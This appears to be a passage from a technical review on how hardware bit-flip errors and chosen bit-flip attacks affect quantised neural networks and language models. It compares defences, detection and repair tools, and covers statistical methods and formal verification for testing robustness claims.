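Measuring sensitivity seems to help when the rotation mixes some channels more than others. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amounts of mixing to channels at random, perplexity on Llama-2-7B after 100 flips was 181,000 instead of 5.31. But RoR's lead on small models depends partly on tuning. Liu and Chen used a setting with wider mixing for models below one billion weights, and they tested it on models including OPT-125M and SmolLM2-360M. With the setting for larger models, SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 1,350 after 50 flips.

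The protection also carried over to other tasks. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B with RoR scored 71.5% on a selection of exam questions, 72% on choosing how a passage continues and 84% on everyday physical reasoning, all close to the intact model's scores. However, the search had aimed to raise perplexity, and Liu and Chen didn't repeat it for each task.

In the image classifier tests, other searches did much more damage than BFA with the same number of flips. A stronger search might therefore defeat RoR with fewer flips than these results suggest.

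The third test considers an attacker who knows Q. To recreate a harmful change ΔW in the original weights, this attacker has to add QᵀΔW to the stored weights, which spreads the change over hundreds or thousands of them. Liu and Chen counted the bit flips needed to recreate one known single-bit failure in each of three models:

| Method | OPT-125M | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
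| FaR | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| RADAR | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| QuaRot-Had | 2,714 | 12,341 | 12,264 |
| RoR | 1,906 | 6,133 | 12,197 |

These counts show how widely the rotations spread an old weakness, but not the fewest flips needed to damage the model with its new weights. On OPT-125M, the guided search raised perplexity above 100 with 79 flips, far fewer than the 1,906 needed to recreate the old failure, although recreating it did more damage, raising perplexity to 2,870. An attacker who knows the defence could also use the guided search.

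The cost of RoR is modest. It adds 0.1% to 0.6% to the stored size of the weights and their scales. The table shows the additional time on an NVIDIA H200, first for reading the prompt and then for generating a token:

| Method | OPT-125M | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | 148.5% / 51.3% | 333.7% / 92.2% | 433.6% / 117.8% | 759.1% / 220.7% |
| RADAR | 2.2% / −1.4% | 3.4% / 31.9% | 4.4% / 123.0% | 4.9% / 130.8% |
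| QuaRot-Had | 68.2% / 15.1% | 13.9% / 7.1% | 22.7% / 5.6% | 15.3% / 4.1% |
| RoR | 14.1% / 9.8% | 9.4% / 0.5% | 6.1% / 4.8% | 5.2% / 4.1% |

Liu and Chen wrote their own versions of FaR and RADAR for this processor, so better-optimised code might narrow the gap.

### Errors outside the linear layers

All these tests kept the scales, word embeddings, normalisation weights and RoR's own stored settings free of errors.

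Omitting the scales matters most. OPT-125M has about 83,000 of them, each a 32-bit floating-point number that applies to a whole set of weights. At 3 errors per 10,000 bits, about 25 of their top exponent bits would flip in every pattern. Each flip would turn a small scale into an extremely large number, so nearly every pattern would probably ruin the model, with or without RoR. The result of no failures therefore depends on keeping the scales free of errors.

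RoR's settings would have about 1,200 wrong bits at the same rate. Some of these bits control how the model reorders the activations, so an error could send values to the wrong weights for every token. The scales and settings together take up only about 1% of the storage, so a designer could keep them in better-protected memory.

The embeddings are harder to ignore because they make up nearly a third of OPT-125M's weights, though only about 4% of Llama-2-7B's. RoR also can't protect normalisation weights in the same way. A normalisation layer multiplies each channel by its own weight, so mixing the channels first would change the result.

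A narrow fault domain can also make an undefended model look safe. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) reports that GPT-2 appeared resilient to single-bit faults, but the test flipped only fraction bits, and only in the first ten layers. In the training experiment on silent data corruption, only exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flips in the three highest exponent bits tested made the evaluation return invalid numbers.

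### What other language model studies left untested

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) measures how single bit flips affect models on 13 tasks. *LM-Fix* detects and repairs changed weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates the damaged part of a model and reduces its influence.

| Study | Errors tested | Number formats | Models | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
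| Huang and colleagues | Random flips, mostly one at a time, in weights, activations and stored context | Mainly 16-bit floating point, with some tests of other formats | Several families, mostly 4 to 9 billion weights | Errors spread over several memory words |
| Tahmasivand and colleagues | 500,000 random single flips per model and format, multiple flips, two chosen attacks | Five formats, but only one model in more than one of them | Nine, from 1 to 30 billion weights | Chosen attacks on more than one model |
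| Karamat and colleagues | Chosen flips in one or two blocks | Eight-bit only | Two Llama models | Random flips and other model families |

Huang and colleagues found that quantised integers recover best from errors, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Karamat and colleagues argue instead that quantisation amplifies the effect of a flip, and chose eight-bit weights for that reason. For random flips, Huang and colleagues' measured ranking is more convincing, because flipping a bit in an integer can't produce the enormous values that a flip in a floating-point exponent can. However, Liu and Chen showed experimentally that a single integer flip can still be catastrophic.

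The studies also differ on which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that activation errors reduced accuracy most in the last three or four blocks, whereas Liu and Chen's three catastrophic weight errors were all in the first few layers. Protecting only the final blocks would leave those weights exposed.

Two of Huang and colleagues' proposed defences work against computing errors but shouldn't transfer to errors in stored weights. One compares a checksum of a matrix multiplication with an expected value calculated from the stored weights. If a weight is already wrong, both values contain the same error and still match. The other generates the first token twice, and a persistent weight error would affect both attempts in the same way.

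*LM-Fix* avoids this problem by running a test text through the model while it is intact and storing a reference answer. It later runs the same text again and compares the final layer's output with the reference. With 200 test tokens, it detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of random single flips and increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, and they barely changed perplexity.

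*LM-Fix* detected errors more reliably as the number of flips increased, but it can repair at most 50 weights per layer. At Liu and Chen's error rate, a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 eight-bit weights would have about 40,000 wrong bits. Detection should therefore transfer from sparse to dense errors, but repair can't. *LM-Fix* also detected and repaired every tested variant of two chosen attacks with 5 to 25 flips, but only on one model. Karamat and colleagues note that an attacker could look for flips that the fixed test text used by *LM-Fix* doesn't reveal.

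*BitFlipScope* can work without any reference. A language model consists of a series of blocks, each of which adds its result to the values passing through:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + α × Fᵢ(hᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the input to block i, Fᵢ is the block's calculation and α is normally 1. Karamat and colleagues vary α between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and measure the change in loss. A damaged block stands out because increasing its α greatly raises the loss and decreasing it lowers the loss. They then set its α to zero, which removes the block's contribution.

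A deliberately chosen bit flip cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on exam questions from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the damaged block raised it to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. When an intact copy was available, using it to replace the damaged weights restored full accuracy.

*BitFlipScope* looks for blocks that differ from the typical one, so it relies on most blocks being undamaged. Random errors at Liu and Chen's rate would hit every block thousands of times. If a single catastrophic bit caused most of the damage, *BitFlipScope* might still find the block containing it. If the damage came from many small errors, no block would stand out, and removing one would probably make the model worse.

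## How should a claim of generalisation be tested?

A fair test of generalisation needs two separate sets of fault patterns, one for building the defence and one for testing it. The easiest way to get the second set is to draw new random patterns from the same error model, but this only tests whether the defence works when faults occur in new locations, not when they are arranged differently, such as along weak columns.

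### Holding out whole chips

Suppose a laboratory has ten chips and has mapped the errors of each at three voltages. Dividing the 30 maps at random would put the same chip in both sets. Most errors at a higher voltage also occur at a lower one, so the network would have trained on many of the errors in its own test. It is safer to divide the maps by chip:

1. Set four chips aside. They should include an arrangement of errors, such as weak columns, that none of the other six has.
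2. Train the network on the other six chips at the middle voltage only, and use the same maps to choose every setting, such as the clipping limit.
3. Test it on those six chips at the higher and lower voltages. The higher voltage matters because networks trained on a fixed pattern can fail when errors disappear.
4. Test it on the four new chips at all three voltages.
5. Report each result separately, so that a good average can't hide a failure on one kind of chip.

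In the second step, the test should fix the network before varying the error rate, because a device normally runs a single network. Stutz and colleagues' summary plots instead show the best of many networks at each bit error rate. By this measure, random training consistently beats clipping on TinyImageNet, even though they struggled to find one setting that did so at several rates.

Every network in a comparison should be tested on the same fault patterns. Stutz and colleagues drew patterns for 50 simulated chips once and reused them for every network, so an unusually easy draw would have helped all the networks. But after many comparisons, the chosen settings may suit those 50 patterns in particular, so the final test needs new ones.

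### Moving the weights around

An experimenter can get several tests from one chip by shifting the weights along its fault map, but the size of the shift matters. If a row holds 64 bits and each weight has eight, each column still holds the same bit position after a shift by any whole number of weights. A weak column that holds the lowest bits will therefore never hold sign bits.

To include the dangerous case, the experimenter can shift the fault map sideways by one to seven bits, which imitates a chip with the same defect in another column. Shifting the map by whole rows is also useful because it changes which layer is stored in a weak region.

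A small fault map has to be repeated many times to cover a network, but a real chip would have many memory arrays with different weak cells. Where maps of several arrays exist, combining them is more realistic than repeating one.

### Baselines

Every test of a more elaborate defence should include a network with the same quantisation and clipping and nothing else, because almost any defence looks good next to an undefended network. On chip 3, for example, random training with a single clipping limit looked excellent compared with no defence but was slightly worse than clipping alone.

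The comparison should also include other changes to training that add little computation. Stutz and colleagues tested several with random errors in 1% of bits. In networks trained without clipping, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the error from 32.05% to 26.92%, a much smaller reduction than clipping gave. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the error to 37.58%.

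With a clipping limit of 0.05, adding training images with machine-generated labels lowered the error from 7.18% to 6.75%. Training with random errors at a rate of 2%, without these images, lowered it to 6.71%. Without the extra-data baseline, a reader might conclude that only injected errors could produce a gain of this size.

### What the average hides

Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of images under 49 fault patterns and 90% under the fiftieth. Its robust test error, the average over all 50 patterns, is 8.66%. That is only slightly worse than 7%, but one device in 50 would be useless. The standard deviation, about 12 percentage points, would reveal the problem. A good test reports the standard deviation, the worst result, and the share of patterns under which the error exceeds a failure limit chosen in advance.

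Rare failures may also be missing from the sample altogether. In the language model OPT-125M, 5.2% of random patterns were catastrophic. The chance that 50 patterns include none of these is

(1 − 0.052)⁵⁰ ≈ 7%.

About one laboratory in 14 would therefore see no failures and might call the model safe.

The same calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. If K patterns produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value q for which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

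(1 − q)ᴷ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3 / K when K is large.

| Patterns tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million devices.

These bounds hold only for the distribution that produced the patterns. Testing a thousand uniform patterns without a failure limits the failure rate for uniform errors, but not for weak columns. For real hardware, the sample size is the number of chips, however many placements are tried on each. Three chips without a failure leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate across chips, and that assumes the chips were picked at random. Stutz and colleagues deliberately chose chip 2 as a difficult case, which makes the test harder but the sample unrepresentative.

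With enough patterns, the standard deviation can also put an upper bound on the number of bad cases. When Stutz and colleagues retested their randomly trained network on a million patterns, the standard deviation of its error was 0.15 points, so the squared deviations add up to 1,000,000 × 0.15², or 22,500. A single pattern that reduced the network to guessing would be about 83 points above the average and add about 6,900 to this sum, so at most three of the million patterns can have done so. This is much stronger evidence than the average alone, though again only for uniform errors.

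### A guarantee for the average

Stutz and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the true average error can exceed the measured one. With n test images and K fault patterns, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error < measured error + √(ln((n + 1) / δ) / n) × (√K + √n) / √K.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. It applies the inequality once for each image, to show that the K patterns represent all patterns, and once more to show that the n images represent all images. The guarantee can therefore fail in n + 1 ways, which is why n + 1 appears in the formula.

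With 10,000 images, a million patterns and δ = 1%, the margin is 4.1 percentage points. With the usual 50 patterns, it is about 56 points, which is useless in practice. A simpler argument treats each pattern's error over the whole test set as one number. The same inequality then gives smaller margins, about 25 points for 50 patterns and 1.8 for a million. With a million patterns, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of images.

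The guarantee requires patterns and images to be drawn independently from the same distributions as those in real use. The bits within a pattern don't have to be independent, so the guarantee could apply to real chips with weak columns if someone tested a large random sample from the production line. It covers only the average, so it could still hold if a small share of patterns caused catastrophic failures.

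### Sampling single faults

Another kind of test measures how sensitive a network is to one error at a time. Trying every possible flip is usually too slow. Statistical fault injection tries a random sample and estimates p, the share of flips that change the network's answer. To estimate p within a margin E, the sample needs about

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

flips, where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point, this is about 16,600 flips if p is 50% but only 660 if p is 1%. Experimenters usually want a separate estimate for every layer and bit position, so the total can reach hundreds of thousands.

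*TreeFI* reduces this number by taking account of the value that each flip hits. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸, 4 into almost zero, and zero into 2. The method works as follows:

1. Record how often each value occurs in each layer of the intact network.
2. For each bit position, divide the values into intervals in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount.
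3. From the size of that change, guess the probability r that a flip in the interval alters the network's answer.
4. Give each interval a number of flips proportional to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the interval's share of all values.
5. Measure the failure rate in each interval, multiply it by W and add up the results.

The square root is largest when r is 50%, so most of the testing goes to intervals that are common or hard to predict. Suppose one interval holds 90% of the values with r = 95%, and another holds 10% with r = 50%. The second gets about 20% of the flips. If 98% of flips in the first interval and 30% in the second change the answer, the estimate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30% = 91.2%. Pooling the flips without this weighting would give about 84%, because the sample overrepresents the second interval.

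For activations in ResNet8, a very small image classifier, *TreeFI* needed 34,934 flips and 28 minutes. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 flips and more than seven hours, and an exhaustive test took 9.4 million flips. The average differences from the exhaustive results were within the one-point margin. On larger models, *TreeFI* needed up to 72 times fewer flips than the earlier method, but there was no exhaustive result to compare with. For weights, the reduction was smaller, between 6.4 and 17.9 times.

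The saving depends on the guesses in the third step. If r is wrongly guessed to be close to 0 or 1, the interval gets too few flips and the real margin is wider than the stated one. Of 88 settings tried on ResNet8, 28 gave at least one estimate outside the stated margin. The moderate settings that *TreeFI* recommends kept all estimates within it.

The main limitation for questions of transfer is that every test flips a single bit, so the results don't show how thousands of errors act together or what a weak column does. A one-point margin also wouldn't reveal very rare catastrophic bits. If OPT-125M has about 180 such bits among 680 million, as estimated earlier, uniform sampling would need about 11 million single flips for a 95% chance of hitting one.

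### Proving that no flip matters

An attack search looks directly for the most damaging bit flips, but the attack has to suit the defence, and a stronger attack may always exist. Formal verification tries to prove that no fault in a defined set can change the network's answer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for faults that flip up to four bits of any one parameter (a weight or a bias).

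Their verifier first finds intervals that contain every value a flip could produce. The weight from the start of this report is stored as 35 with a scale of 0.01. One flip can turn the integer into −93, 3, 33, 34, 39, 43, 51 or 99, so the verifier checks −93 by itself and then the whole range from 3 to 99. For that range, the weight lies between 0.03 and 0.99. If it multiplies an activation between 0.5 and 1, it contributes between 0.015 and 0.99 to the next layer.

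The verifier carries such ranges through to the output. If the correct class wins throughout, no flip of this weight can change the answer.

A harmless weight can fail this check because the range from 3 to 99 includes many values that no flip produces. The verifier then splits the range in half and tries again. If some weights still fail, it describes the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches for an input and a flip that together change the answer. Any such pair is a working attack, and if none exists, the proof is complete.

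The largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested in full classifies handwritten digits and has five hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 130,000 parameters. Out of 360 cases, the verifier proved 296 safe, found a damaging fault in 10 and reached its one-hour time limit in 54. For networks of up to six million parameters, they ran only the interval check, on a random sample of parameters, so they did not prove any of those networks safe as a whole.

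They also tested small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In all 165 cases the intact network satisfied the required safety property. The verifier proved that the property would still hold after any allowed fault in 14 cases, and found a damaging fault in 133. An average over parameters would still have made these networks look very safe, because the interval check alone cleared at least 98% of the parameters on average.

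A proof covers every location for the faults in its set, so that set contains no unfamiliar patterns left to test. But the set is small because it includes only faults in a single parameter. At eight bits per parameter, the 130,000-parameter network has about a million bits. Even at an error rate of one bit in a million, about 28% of random patterns would contain two or more errors, usually in different parameters. Extending the proof to two parameters would mean covering 8.4 billion pairs.

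The proofs also apply only to the 20 digits chosen for each network and small regions around them, and they assume that the scales are intact. For now, verification seems most useful for small safety-critical networks and for finding the few parameters that most need error correction.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| New random patterns | Average error and failure rate under one error model | Performance when errors follow another arrangement |
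| Held-out chips and voltages | Transfer to real patterns not used in training | A low failure rate in production, without hundreds of randomly chosen chips |
| Attack search | That a given number of flips can do at least this much damage | That no attack can do more |
| Statistical fault injection | The average effect of single flips in each layer and bit position | The effect of many errors together, or very rare catastrophic bits |
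| Formal verification | That no fault in a defined set changes the answer for given inputs | Safety against larger sets of faults or on other inputs |
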